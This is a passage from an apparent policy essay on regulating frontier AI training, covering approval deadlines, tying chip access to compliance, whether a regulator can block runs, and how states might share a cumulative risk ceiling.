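A developer that reports honestly might wait for approval while a careless rival trains without telling anyone. The regulator can shorten the wait by assessing plans while the developer prepares its chips and data, and the law could set the regulator a deadline of, for example, 60 days. Some checks could also take place during waits that companies impose on themselves. Parekh (2026), in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, describes Anthropic's new rule of waiting 14 days before a new model helps to improve the next one, much less than the 60 to 90 days Amodei would require of everybody by law. A company seems willing to accept a longer delay if its rivals must accept it too.

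Evading the rules has to leave a developer worse off than complying with them. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* suggests making access to the latest chips conditional on joining the regulatory scheme. This would be effective with companies that buy their chips openly, but less so with a government that makes its own or buys smuggled ones. Some unfairness to developers that comply would remain unless their rivals' governments adopted the same rules.

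### Assessment without the power to refuse

If the regulator could only inform decisions, as in most impact assessment, and could not refuse a run, developers could ignore the ceiling.

Amodei's outline would give the government authority to block unsafe models, but the White House accord does not. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the signatories agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by the end of December 2026, and would aim to have a board committee review compliance by 31 January 2027. The Center for AI Safety points to the accord's statement that it may eventually make sense to turn these steps into law.

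New legislation is conceivable but uncertain. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January (Parekh 2026, *Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*), but President Trump could still veto a bill (Punto Informatico). Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want a permanent ban on AI too powerful for humans to control (Common Dreams). Such a ban would take those systems out of the scheme, leaving the regulator to assess the runs below that level.

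A regulator that could only publish its findings might still persuade Larkspur to choose staged access, because the company would lose little by it and the published study would make refusing embarrassing. But it could not stop a ninth or tenth run once earlier runs had reached the cumulative limit. That is a serious loss for a scheme about cumulative harm, and legislators who give the regulator only the power to inform should not call that limit a ceiling.

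### If only one state adopts it

How much one state can reduce the total risk alone depends on how much of it comes from that state's own developers. Only the few states that host leading developers can reduce it much by themselves. Suppose that all the world's runs together create a 5 per cent chance of the disaster each year. If one state's runs account for 3 percentage points and it cuts that to 1, the total falls to about 3 per cent. If they account for only 0.2 points, stopping all of them still leaves the total at about 4.8 per cent.

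If Larkspur moved its training across the border, its 0.19 points would leave the register but still count toward the world's total, and the training might have weaker security. Legislators could respond by applying the rules to every frontier model sold in the country, wherever it was trained, as the EU's AI Act does for models on the European market. That would cover foreign developers that wanted customers there, but a study done at the point of sale would come after the training run.

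Some benefits don't depend on other states. The regulator could warn foreign governments about any shared flaw its evaluators found, and staged access would give foreign defenders time to prepare. A working register would also give other governments a tested form and definitions to copy, which they now lack.

States that adopted the scheme together would have to divide the ceiling, just as the ICJ expects states to co-operate on emission targets and share the burdens of collective climate policy equitably. For AI, equal shares would give a country with one developer as much room as a country with ten. Shares based on past training would favour the countries that had trained the most. Shares based on population would give most of the room to countries with no frontier developers, which could sell it to the others or leave it unused and so lower the total.
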